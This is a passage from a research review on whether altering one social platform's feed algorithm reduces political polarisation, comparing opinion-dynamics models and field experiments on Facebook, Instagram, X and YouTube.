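Somazzi and colleagues assume that Facebook is a platform of this kind, which fits the low share of political content in Facebook feeds in 2020. But the feed was not neutral, because the median user's share of content from like-minded sources was about 36 percentage points higher than the share from opposing ones.

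Facebook could matter in the model even with a low political focus. If it takes up 80% of people's time, has a sixth of the political platform's influence (K = 0.5 instead of 3), and has the same 36-point imbalance in its contacts, each camp settles at 0.72. If Facebook then balanced its feed perfectly for everyone, each camp would fall by about 23%, to 0.56. These values of K are guesses. The experiment on like-minded posts did not test this prediction, because it changed the feeds of only some users for three months. But the explanation for Facebook's weak result works only if Facebook's true K was low enough, and nobody has estimated that value.

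The last row of the table depends on Somazzi and colleagues' assumption that each person's total activity is fixed, so less time on one platform means more time on the other. They acknowledge that people might instead turn to traditional media or stop following the news. In that case a less engaging neutral platform would not make anyone more polarised, because nobody would spend more time on the political one.

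The model leaves out television, which probably makes it overstate the effect of interventions. In the model, someone who hears from nobody online drifts to neutrality, but a person who watches a partisan channel every night would not. Somazzi and colleagues note that the model could represent broadcasters by giving each person a resting opinion other than zero (neutral), but they leave this for future work.

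Suppose we add television to the simplified equation, and that television alone would keep the camps at +0.5 and −0.5. If people spend a fifth of their time on the political platform, the camps settle at about +1.10 and −1.10. Halving that platform's K reduces this to 0.79 on either side, whereas without television it would have ended polarisation. Abolishing the platform still leaves the camps at 0.5, so in this example the platform accounts for slightly more than half of the polarisation, and no change to it can remove the rest.

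The model also leaves out affective polarisation. It represents people's positions on one issue, but not whether they like or dislike each other. It could help explain why a new feed left policy views unchanged, but not results from feeling thermometers, which measure how warmly people feel towards a group.

None of the model's numbers come from data on how people divide their time or how much each platform influences them. Somazzi and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in October 2023, and no journal version seems to have followed. There is somewhat more evidence for the single-platform model they started from. Baumann and colleagues compared that model with Twitter debates about abortion, gun control and Obamacare. In both the model and the debates, more active users had more extreme opinions, and people's opinions resembled those of the accounts they were connected to.

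*The drivers of online polarization* (Valensise, Cinelli and Quattrociocchi, 2022) measured how closely several such models matched the distribution of opinions on Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab. Its own model captured extreme polarisation better than Baumann and colleagues' did. But several mechanisms can produce the same distribution of opinions, so a good match is weak evidence about what would happen if a platform changed its recommender. *Social Physics* (2026), a manifesto for the field, argues that opinion models are valuable mainly because they isolate mechanisms. Used in that way, the model of two competing platforms shows that a small share of people's time can keep two camps apart, but it cannot show whether that happened in the United States in 2020.

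## Do other models with several sources agree?

Other models give different results for how much changing one platform can reduce polarisation, and in some of them the change increases it. The results differ mostly because of a few assumptions about how people respond to what they see and how other sources respond to the change.

### Opinions as weighted averages

The simplest approach treats a person's opinion as an average of what they hear. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give a version with one source:

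new opinion = (1 − α) × old opinion + α × recommended content

The number α, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the content influences the person. If the content stays the same, the opinion moves closer to it at every step. With several sources, the opinion settles at the average of their positions, with each source weighted by its share of the total influence, w. Changing one source then has a simple effect:

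change in opinion = w × change in that source

Suppose opinions run from −1 to 1, and a platform has 20% of the influence over the supporters of two parties. It shows each side content that averages 0.6 in that side's direction, and everything else they hear averages 0.4 in the same direction. The two sides settle at +0.44 and −0.44, a distance of 0.88. If the platform halves the slant of its content, each side moves 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 toward 0, and the distance falls by about 14%, to 0.76. If the platform's content averaged 0 for both sides, they would still be 0.64 apart.

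In this model, other sources only dilute the effect of changing a platform. The effect is proportional to the platform's weight and to the size of the change, so any change, however small, has some effect. But the effect appears gradually. If people move 5% of the remaining distance to their eventual opinions each week (an invented figure), a 12-week experiment would capture only 46% of the eventual effect.

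Friends are also a source. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that diversifying each user's recommendations may achieve little if people interact mainly with others who think alike. But friends can also strengthen a change that applies to everyone. If half of the influence on a person comes from friends on their own side, changing everyone's feed eventually has twice the effect on that person as changing only theirs, because the friends' views shift too instead of holding the person back.

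### Thresholds

The effect stops being proportional if the recommender reacts to the user. In another example from De Pasquale and colleagues, opinions run from 0 to 1, and the recommender shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. As a result, people who start at 0.49 and 0.51 end up at opposite extremes.

That example has no other sources. Suppose we add some that average 0.45 and give the platform 10% of the influence. Someone who sees content at 1 settles at 0.505, just high enough for the recommender to keep showing it. Someone who sees content at 0 settles at 0.405. Their opinions differ even though their other sources are identical. If the platform's influence is halved to 5%, the first person drifts down towards 0.4775, falls below 0.5 on the way, and starts to see the same content as the second. Both end up at 0.4275. In the weighted average, halving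 the platform's influence would have halved the difference between them, but here it removes the difference. This happens once the platform's influence falls below about 9%, and the model of two competing platforms has a similar cut-off.

Thresholds also appear if people ignore views too far from their own, an assumption known as bounded confidence. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen's *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) models a single platform with opinions from −1 to 1, where users are influenced only by posts within 0.45 of their own opinion. For a user at 0.6, replacing posts at −0.5 with posts at 0.1 has no effect because the new posts are still 0.5 away, but replacing them with posts at 0.2 does. A company could therefore make a large change to its feed without any effect, then see one after a small further change.

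Timing can also matter. When Zhao and colleagues' recommender chose the posts closest to each user's opinion, users separated into like-minded groups before their opinions diverged much. Polarisation came later but was eventually more intense. Zhao and colleagues suggest that platforms should change their recommendations early, and change who is connected to whom once groups have formed.

### What if distant views repel people?

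In all these examples, people move towards any view that influences them, so exposure to a wider range of views tends to bring them together. The same is true in *Popularity-driven interactions in multilayer bounded-confidence opinion dynamics* (2026), which adds a platform-wide "explore" feed to a network of friends. The feed makes people's opinions more alike because it mixes views from across the population.

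Araújo studied what happens if distant views push people away instead. In the model, 200 simulated people with opinions between −1 and 1 move around a two-dimensional space. Each person gives a fixed share of their attention to a platform and the rest to people nearby, so more attention to the platform means less offline influence. Offline, people respond only to those whose opinions are within 0.3 of their own. Online, each person has a ten-slot feed that the platform keeps refilling with other users' content.

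Araújo compared three recommenders. A neutral one ignored opinions, a like-minded one favoured content close to the user's opinion, and a controversy-seeking one favoured content about 0.8 away from it.

When views could only attract each other, the results were the usual ones. People who moved around little formed about seven separate clusters of opinion. Neutral online contact merged these into three or four when it took up 20% to 30% of their attention, while a like-minded feed preserved the echo chambers.

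Araújo then assumed that people move towards views within 0.3 of their own, ignore those between 0.3 and 0.9 away, and move away from anything more distant. People gave the platform 60% of their attention. Polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions (maximum 1), reached 0.98 with the neutral feed, 0.89 with the controversy-seeking feed and 0.66 with the like-minded feed. The neutral feed produced almost complete polarisation without any echo chambers, since people saw both sides equally.

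The reason is easiest to see once the population has split into two equal camps, at +y and −y. Posts from a person's own camp match what the person already thinks and have no effect. Posts from the other camp push the person further out. The camps therefore move apart at the speed

dy/dt = 2ληpy

where λ is the platform's share of attention, η is the strength of repulsion (0.4 in the main simulations) and p is the share of the feed that comes from the other camp. When the camps are at +0.6 and −0.6, p is 50% for the neutral feed, 99.8% for the controversy-seeking feed and only 0.8% for the like-minded feed.

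The controversy-seeking feed therefore separates the camps fastest at first. The separation slows as they approach the extremes, because opponents are then almost 2 apart, much further than the distance of 0.8 that the feed favours. The neutral feed keeps showing the other camp half the time and overtakes the controversy-seeking feed.

In this model, other sources slow polarisation but don't reduce it in the long run. By Araújo's equation, the camps take about 400 times as long to get from 0.6 to 1 with a like-minded feed as with a neutral one, but they end up equally polarised. Halving the platform's share of attention doubles the time, and any share above zero still drives the camps apart. In the simulations, a neutral feed with only 5% to 10% of people's attention was enough for nearly maximal polarisation.

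This depends heavily on what the other sources are like. Offline contacts never pull the two camps together, because people ignore anyone whose opinion is more than 0.3 from their own. The result could change if some offline influence came from moderate sources that both camps trusted. A neutral feed with 20% of people's attention pushes each camp outwards at 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 times y. If a tenth of the other 80%, which is offline, pulled people towards zero, the inward pull would also be 0.08 times y, and the camps would stop moving apart. A little more would bring them closer together. This calculation is not in the paper, but it suggests that a modest amount of influence from trusted moderate sources could outweigh the repulsion.

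Araújo found the same ranking of feeds with up to 1,600 people, and when everyone was equally influential. But none of the model's numbers come from data, and Araújo calls repulsion a contested mechanism. Controlled laboratory experiments have found little sign of it, and the longitudinal study that supports it was about teenagers' taste in clothes. In one field experiment, a month of liberal content on Twitter made Republicans more conservative, while conservative content had no statistically significant effect on Democrats. In another field experiment, news from the opposing side reduced affective polarisation.

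The Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues showed people less like-minded content. This should have reduced polarisation if distant views attract people and increased it if they repel them, but it did neither. The result is inconclusive because both reactions may be weak, or they may occur in different people and cancel out. Araújo suggests checking whether they cancel out by comparing participants who accept a wide range of views with those who accept only a narrow range.

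### Outlets that react to one another

So far only the platform and its users have changed. A new recommender might also lead television channels, news sites and rival platforms to change what they offer.

*Opinion dynamics on interacting networks* (Quattrociocchi, Caldarelli and Scala, 2014) simulates 10,000 people who exchange opinions with friends and also hear from media outlets. People adjust only to opinions within a set tolerance of their own. Each outlet moves towards the most followed of the other outlets it is linked to. In this version, people reach consensus once their tolerance is about half the full range of opinion.

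The researchers then made half of the links between outlets hostile, so that an outlet would move away from a popular rival instead of copying it. People never reached full consensus, even if they were open to every opinion they heard. When they were very open to differing opinions, they became more divided again, because they followed outlets that kept moving apart.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues did not test a change to a single outlet, and people in their model pick outlets at random, unlike real audiences. Still, the hostile links suggest that making a very popular platform more moderate could backfire, because rivals that define themselves against it might move further from the centre.

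Economists have studied the same possibility by asking which slant is most profitable for newspapers. Mullainathan and Shleifer's *The Market for News* (2005) models newspapers that slant the news by leaving facts out. Readers enjoy news that confirms their beliefs, but they dislike very heavy slant. If beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a newspaper with no competitor slants towards the average reader, at 0, provided it can still attract everyone. Two competing newspapers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, beyond the beliefs of their most extreme readers. Similar newspapers have to compete on price, so each can charge more by differing greatly from the other.

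Mullainathan and Shleifer normally assume that each reader buys one of two newspapers, but they also consider a "conscientious reader" who reads both. If the newspapers slant in opposite directions, this reader can get all the facts, but only by comparing the two, because each prints what the other leaves out. If all readers share the same bias, both newspapers leave out the same facts and reading the second adds nothing. Mullainathan and Shleifer treat conscientious readers as hypothetical, and too few to affect what newspapers print.

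Their equations can also show what happens if a law changes one newspaper, although they did not study this themselves. Suppose the law moves the newspaper at 1.5 to 0. Its rival's most profitable position then shifts from −1.5 to −2. The distance between the newspapers would have fallen from 3 to 1.5 if the rival had stayed where it was, but it falls only to 2, so the rival's reaction cancels a third of the reduction. The rival's share of readers also drops from a half to a third. The intervention still works in this example, but it leaves one side with a smaller and more extreme audience.

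Outlets can have a reason to fragment their audience even if readers start unbiased. *Manufactured Ignorance* (Jann and Schottmüller, 2025) argues that outlets may deliberately make their reporting less informative, because this makes them less interchangeable and weakens price competition.

Perego and Yuksel (2022), in *Media Competition and Social Disagreement*, get a similar result with outlets that don't try to mislead anyone. In their example of a healthcare bill, everyone wants to know whether the bill would improve the quality of care, but people differ in how much they care about its effects on the budget deficit and on redistribution. Each outlet has limited space, and an outlet without competitors concentrates on the quality of care because that interests everyone. As more outlets enter, each serves a narrower audience and gives more space to what that audience cares about.

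People then become better informed about their own concerns, but their opinions of the bill have less in common. Perego and Yuksel call this disagreement, which is different from both issue polarisation and affective polarisation. In a society of more than about 22 people, everyone is worse off, because other people's votes depend less on the concerns everyone shares.

In the main version of Perego and Yuksel's model, each person uses at most one outlet, but they also consider a version where people can divide their time among several. Even then, people are worse off in a perfectly competitive market than with a single outlet, because they use the extra choice to get news that more closely matches their own concerns. The result can reverse if competition also makes people much better informed overall.

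The value of having several sources therefore depends on how people use them. Mullainathan and Shleifer's conscientious reader uses a second source to check the first, whereas Perego and Yuksel's readers use it to find more of what already interests them. Surveys that only count sources cannot show which of these people are doing. In Perego and Yuksel's model, a company also has little reason to change its feed voluntarily, since an outlet that returned to shared concerns would become less attractive to its audience. Both models involve prices, which most social platforms do not charge, but Perego and Yuksel note that advertising could serve the same function.

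### Policing hate on one platform

The strongest claim that a single-platform intervention can backfire comes from research on organised hate. Johnson, Leahy and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden resilience and adaptive dynamics of the global online hate ecology*, mapped groups and pages that promote hatred of some community, both on Facebook and on VKontakte, a social network based in Russia. Many of these "hate clusters", as they call them, link to one another across platforms.

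Their model has a ring of hate groups on a loosely policed platform. Material can travel around the ring or take a shortcut through links to a better-policed platform. The shortcut carries a risk of sanctions, which adds to its distance in the model. This risk rises with the number of links, because more links attract more attention from moderators.

If there are many links, removing some of them makes the remaining shortcuts safer, and material can spread more easily. Using Johnson and colleagues' formula with 100 groups, and with the extra distance set equal to the number of links, the average route between two groups has these lengths:

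| Links to the better-policed platform | Average route between two groups |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 29.3 |
| 15 | 23.3 |
| 5 | 30.8 |

Moderators who want to lengthen the average route instead shorten it by a fifth when they remove half of the 30 links. The groups end up further apart than they started only after moderators remove most of the links.

The model also predicts that platforms that police themselves separately will create "dark pools", isolated parts of less policed platforms where hate groups are closely connected. Johnson, Leahy and colleagues argued in *Social media cluster dynamics create resilient global hate highways* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, that moderators could make this much less likely by coordinating across platforms. That version also describes a threshold at which a gradual rise in the risk of sanctions can cause groups to reroute their links abruptly.

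Some of the behaviour the model is based on has been observed. After Facebook banned the Ku Klux Klan, nearly 60 Klan groups remained on VKontakte. When Ukraine's government later banned VKontakte, Klan supporters returned to Facebook and wrote the Klan's name in Cyrillic, which made it harder for English-language software to detect. A later study, *Unprecedented reach and rich online journeys drive hate and extremism globally* (2023), describes communities that temporarily leave a platform to avoid its moderators. It concludes that regulation focused on large platforms "will likely be ineffective".

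We can learn little about mass polarisation from these findings. The people in the model have no opinions that could change, and the model measures how easily material travels between groups that are already committed to it. The later study followed people on VKontakte who each joined between 1 and 403 hate communities in under six months. They are hardly typical of people who get some of their news on Facebook. Johnson and colleagues studied bans and the removal of links, while most interventions proposed against polarisation change how a platform ranks posts. A banned group has an obvious reason to go elsewhere, but an ordinary user may not notice that some posts have moved down the feed. Time on Facebook hardly changed when Nyhan and colleagues tried this.

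### The assumptions that decide the prediction

Four assumptions account for most of the differences between these models.

| Assumption | If this holds | If the opposite holds | Measured? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How people respond to content | Proportional: the effect is the platform's weight times the change | Threshold: a change may do nothing, or a great deal | No |
| What distant views do | Attract: a more mixed feed brings people together | Repel: a more mixed feed drives people apart | Yes, with mixed results |
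| How people divide their attention | Fixed: other sources only dilute the change | Chosen: people may look elsewhere for what the platform removed | Partly |
| What other sources do | Fixed: nothing offsets the diluted effect | Adapting: rivals may cancel some of it, or add to it | Only in other settings |

To find out whether people respond in proportion to the size of a change, researchers would have to test several sizes, such as removing a quarter, half or all of the hostile posts from different users' feeds. Meta's 2020 experiments on the chronological feed and on like-minded posts each compared only one altered feed with the usual one. A weak result from such an experiment could mean that the effect is proportional but small, or that the change was too small to reach a threshold.

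Attention is easier to measure. Experiments have recorded how long people spend on a platform after it changes, and economists have estimated diversion rates, the shares of the time people stop spending on one platform that go to particular alternatives. Both measure time rather than political content.

There is some evidence that news outlets adapt to competition. Perego and Yuksel cite Julia Cagé's research on French local newspapers between 1944 and 2014, which linked more competition to lower-quality information. But a new newspaper entering a French town is a different kind of change from a new recommender on Facebook.

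## What have experiments on one platform's feed found?

Several individual-level field experiments have changed one platform's feed for some users while the platform stayed the same for everyone else. Participants could still watch television, read news sites and use other apps, so the results include any dilution of the feed change's effect by those sources.

Changes to Facebook's and Instagram's feeds in 2020 had no detectable effect on polarisation. On X, one experiment changed how people felt about the other party, and another changed their views on policy. The difference between the platforms makes it easier to judge which explanations of the Facebook results are plausible.

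### Less like-minded content, or no ranking at all

Nyhan and colleagues ranked like-minded posts lower for about half of 23,377 Facebook users between 24 September and 23 December 2020. They used the strongest setting that would not leave some people's feeds nearly empty. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw. On average, people in the control group saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while people in the treated group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources.

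Most of the missing like-minded content was replaced by content from sources with no clear leaning, whose share rose by about 10 percentage points, to 35.9%. The share from opposing sources rose by about 7 points, to 27.9%. Participants with the altered feed engaged with the like-minded posts they saw at a higher rate than the control group did, and with opposing posts at a lower rate.

The researchers surveyed participants twice after the election, while the altered feed was still running. They tested eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and beliefs about election misconduct, and found no measurable effect on any of them. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations (SD) of zero. An additional analysis ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of the eight.

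An effect of 0.12 SD would be about a ninth of the rise in American affective polarisation since 1978, so the experiment does not rule out effects that are small but not trivial. It was more sensitive to changes in affective polarisation, for which Nyhan and colleagues calculate that their sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.019 SD.

Guess and colleagues tested a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram. People given this feed saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. But on Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. After three months, the researchers found no significant change in issue polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge.

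Some of these changes might increase polarisation and others reduce it, so their effects could have cancelled out. The experiment cannot separate their effects, because a chronological feed makes all the changes at once. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) quotes Guess as saying that ranking and features that help posts go viral "substantially shape people's experience" on the platforms, but that there was limited evidence of effects on attitudes and behaviour elsewhere. In a companion experiment on reshared posts, his team again detected no effect on beliefs or opinions.

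### Removing and adding hostile posts

Piccardi and colleagues changed a narrower part of the feed, hostile political posts. They recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024, left their feeds alone for three days and then altered some of the feeds for seven days. One experiment, with 727 people, moved hostile political posts down the feed, and another, with 529, added more of them. Each experiment had its own control group. Moving the posts down cut people's exposure to them by 91.2%, and adding posts raised it by 23.1%.

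In a survey the day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People who had seen more hostile posts rated the other party 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller than 2 degrees. The findings are more credible because the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions and short surveys placed inside the feed gave similar results.

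Most participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues also report no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans in the *Science* version of *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025).

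It is unclear how long the effect lasts. Seeing fewer hostile posts reduced anger by about 5 points and sadness by about 4 on a 100-point scale when people answered inside the feed, but the survey afterwards found no significant difference in emotions. Nobody asked participants about the other party again weeks later.

The experiment does not show whether attitudes change in proportion to the hostile posts people see. If they did, removing 91% of these posts should have had about four times the effect of adding 23%. The two estimated effects were about the same size, but their confidence intervals include true effects of 3.5 and 0.9 degrees, which would fit that ratio. The added posts also differed from the removed ones, because the researchers chose them to match participants' own attitudes.

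### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Zhuravskaya and colleagues tested X's own algorithm in the experiment that seemed to show that a feed's influence can continue after people stop using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment in full. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers asked 4,965 active American users which feed they had been using, then randomly assigned each of them to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 85% said they had mostly or always stayed on their assigned feed.

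This let the researchers measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and of switching it off for the other 3,759.

Switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 SD (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the algorithm off changed views on policy and current events by only 0.017 SD, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch had a detectable effect on an index that combined partisanship and affective polarisation.

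The shift to the right seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unaffected. If so, the algorithm increased issue polarisation, which it would not have done if both parties had moved together. The sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off by whom people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed did. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who already used the algorithm kept following the same accounts after it was switched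 off, so their chronological feeds still showed posts from those accounts.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers compared two groups who had chosen different feeds before the experiment, rather than switching the same people from one feed to the other and back. Those groups may react differently to the same content. Adjusting for age, education and other measured characteristics did not remove the difference between them, but people who bother to choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways the survey did not measure.

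In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) had 243 X users spend one week on the algorithmic feed and one on the chronological feed in late 2023. As in the larger experiment, the algorithm showed less news, but the news came from less extreme and less like-minded sources than in the chronological feed. This differs from what Gauthier and colleagues found, but both findings can be true, because Wang and colleagues judged the sources of news, while Gauthier and colleagues classified all political posts, including those by activists. Whether an algorithm appears moderate or extreme therefore depends partly on which posts are counted.

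### Did people's other news change?

The effect of changing a feed also depends on what people read elsewhere. They could seek out the material they no longer see, or the feed could lead them to new sources. Nyhan and colleagues asked participants about their media use and found little sign that they had sought out the missing material. Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, measured what people read elsewhere directly, by recording the news sites they visited.

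Levy recruited Facebook users in early 2018 and offered some of them subscriptions to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, and others up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. About half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one. Facebook's recommender then selected which of the outlets' posts to show them. About two months later, 17,635 people answered a final survey. A group of 1,835 had installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds and their visits to news sites.

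The offers changed only a small part of the feed. In the first two weeks, people offered outlets from the other side saw 31 extra posts from them, while a typical feed in the control group contained 2,335 posts. Their visits to those outlets' websites rose by 79%, from 1.7 to about 3 in two weeks. They did not offset this by visiting more outlets from their own side. Levy found that the news sites visited by people offered liberal outlets and by people offered conservative outlets differed in slant by 14% of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives. The effect faded but was still detectable after twelve weeks, although by then many people had removed the extension.

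Many of these visits began with a link on Facebook. Other visits may also have risen, but that estimate is imprecise. The extension recorded only activity in one browser on a computer, so it missed television and most reading on phones.

Levy offered some people news from the other side and others news from their own, and the first group became less polarised than the second. The thermometer gap was 0.58 degrees smaller in the first group, or 0.96 degrees smaller among people who accepted the offer. On a broader index of affective polarisation, the effects were 0.03 and 0.06 standard deviations. Political opinions did not change. Levy thinks participants may have come to understand the other side's arguments without finding them persuasive.

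He also roughly estimated how a different Facebook feed would change the thermometer gap. The gap would fall by 3.94 degrees if people saw as much news from the other side as from their own, and by 0.25 to 0.62 degrees if their feeds were only as balanced as the news sites they visit without going through Facebook. The second estimate is a better guide to how much Facebook adds to the one-sidedness already in people's other news. Both estimates rely on a small group of participants, and neither accounts for people leaving Facebook if its feed changed that much.

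In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users and analysed the 1,188 who watched enough videos. For two weeks, a browser extension played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes, so that YouTube would recommend videos as if the user watched news. The news videos came from reliable outlets with varied politics.

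News rose from about 8% to 16% of the videos YouTube recommended to this group, and from 4.5% to 18.7% of the videos they watched. Their viewing also became less one-sided. A week after the extension stopped, news still made up 8.7% of what they watched. A banner reminding another group of the benefits of news had no effect, so recommendations seem to have influenced viewing more than encouragement did.

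Yu and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation or other attitudes, but this is weak evidence that there was none. They mainly tested whether people who watched more news had different attitudes, rather than comparing the randomly assigned groups. Even that comparison, with 430 people in one group and 336 in the other, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 SD or larger. Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would help, but probably not enough to detect an effect as small as Levy's. The researchers tracked behaviour only on YouTube, so we do not know whether participants watched or read less news elsewhere.

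### Why did some experiments find nothing?

The experiments with the largest changes or the longest durations did not have the largest effects.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Affective polarisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content on Facebook | 3 months | No detectable change |
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram | 3 months | No detectable change |
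| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | No detectable change |
| Levy | News from the other side instead of one's own | 2 months | Gap 0.58 degrees smaller |
| Yu and colleagues | More news on YouTube | 2 weeks | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 91% fewer hostile posts on X | 1 week | Other party 2.11 degrees warmer |

The length of the experiment does not by itself explain why Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on polarisation. They ran their final surveys eleven to thirteen weeks after the feed changed, whereas feelings changed within a week in the experiment on X and within two months in Levy's experiment on Facebook. Media effects may still build up over years, and a three-month experiment cannot undo the effects of a decade on Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between long-standing and newer users, which is some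 evidence against such a build-up, but few American adults in 2020 were new to social media altogether.

Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings during the 2024 campaign, so the intensity of an election campaign is not a sufficient explanation either. Both adding and removing hostile posts had effects, which counts against the idea that removing divisive content helps less than adding it harms, at least for content this hostile.

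The amount of hostile material each experiment removed better explains their different results. Nyhan and colleagues greatly changed the sources people saw, but the average participant saw only 1.24 fewer uncivil posts a day, out of about 8. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study saw about 158 posts a day before the change, and about a tenth of these were hostile by the study's definition. Removing 91% of the hostile posts would mean roughly 15 fewer a day. The two studies defined hostility differently, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap is large.

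The effect of changing one platform on its users' total exposure to hostile material is the proportion removed from that platform multiplied by the platform's share of the total. Suppose that Facebook and X each supplied a fifth of the hostile material their users came across. Removing 15% of it from Facebook would reduce the total for Facebook users by 3%. Removing 91% of it from X would reduce the total for X users by about 18%, six times as much.

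The size of the change cannot fully explain the different results, because Levy found an effect after adding a few dozen posts. The kind of content probably matters too. Levy's participants received news from the other political side, whereas those in the like-minded experiment mainly saw more content from sources with no clear leaning.

If Gauthier and colleagues are right, a chronological feed changes little because it still shows posts from accounts that people followed because of the algorithm. This could explain why views on issues did not change when Guess and colleagues switched the algorithm off. It explains the results for affective polarisation less well, because affective polarisation did not change on X even when the algorithm was switched on.

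It also fits the like-minded experiment poorly, because that experiment moved down posts from accounts people already followed. However, participants still saw 92 like-minded posts a day, which may have been enough to maintain their existing views.

### Meta's emergency measures

Another objection is that Facebook's usual algorithm changed while Guess and colleagues were comparing it with the chronological feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the 2020 election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible.

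Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy content fell by about 24% from 3 November, and 51 of the experiment's 91 days came after this change. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of this difference, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation.

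Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have changed their results. Their critics reply that this caveat does not cover the problem, because the comparison group's own feed changed partway through the study. Bagchi and colleagues also urge caution about their own estimate, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, the dates do not match exactly, and a surge of false election claims might have hidden a larger effect of the measures.

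A rough calculation suggests that the criticism weakens the finding about misinformation without reversing it. Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy items and the algorithmic feed 59, and the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic feed's number by 24% throughout the experiment. Without those measures, the algorithmic feed would have contained about 78. The normal algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the difference would have been about half as large.

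The criticism matters less for polarisation. In the control group of the like-minded experiment, sources that Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation supplied only 0.76% of what people saw. Undoing a 24% reduction would raise that to 1%, an increase of less than one post a day. That seems too small to turn a result near zero into a large one. The measures may have changed other things, though, and the exact effects and timing of most of them are still not public. If they also made the ranked feed less hostile, the experiment would have understated the benefit of leaving Facebook's normal algorithm.

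This problem affects Nyhan and colleagues' experiment less, because both of its groups used the ranked feed and the measures could have affected both. But the measures may have left less hostile material for the intervention to remove.

### Dilution does not always erase an effect

People in the experiments on X also had other sources of news. Piccardi and colleagues' participants spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X, and half spent less than 20. Changing the hostile posts they saw there still changed how they felt about the other party. Gauthier and colleagues changed policy views by switching on a single algorithm. These results show that other sources don't always cancel out a change to one feed.

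The effects might still have been larger without those other sources. If other sources weaken the effects, people who rely more on the platform should respond more strongly. Levy found no difference in how political opinions responded between people who got most of their news from social media and everyone else. But his intervention had almost no effect on opinions, so there was little for other sources to weaken.

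Dilution should also be relatively weak on X. About a third of the posts seen by participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study concerned politics or social issues, though the study excluded people for whom that share was below 5%. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, nearly half of posts were political. The share was far lower in the median Facebook user's feed in 2020, although the Facebook study used a narrower definition. Both X studies recruited active users, and Gauthier and colleagues expect smaller effects among occasional users.

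These results fit the model of two competing platforms, in which a platform with a small share of people's time can matter if it is political enough. They do not confirm the model, because researchers also have more to remove from a feed full of hostile posts, and that alone could explain the larger effect.

People's other news sources dilute a change to one platform less if they shift in the same direction, as they did in Levy's experiment. When the news in someone's Facebook feed became one standard deviation more conservative, the news sites they visited became 0.31 standard deviations more conservative.

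## Does changing several platforms, or removing one, do more?

If people's other sources dilute the effect of changing one platform, changing several at once should have a larger effect. The largest experiment to try this reduced affective polarisation only slightly, by about as much as changing X alone. But it altered only a few minutes of each person's day, so it is a poor test of dilution. Removing a platform is a bigger change, but most experiments that paid people to leave Facebook found no clear fall in polarisation. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left became more hostile to other ethnic groups.

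### Changing Facebook, X and Reddit together

Stray and colleagues held a competition for ranking methods that might improve relations between political groups. They tested three winning entries and two methods of their own on 9,386 Americans, using a browser extension that altered feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. Each person had the same method on all three platforms, except the control group, which kept the platforms' usual ranking.

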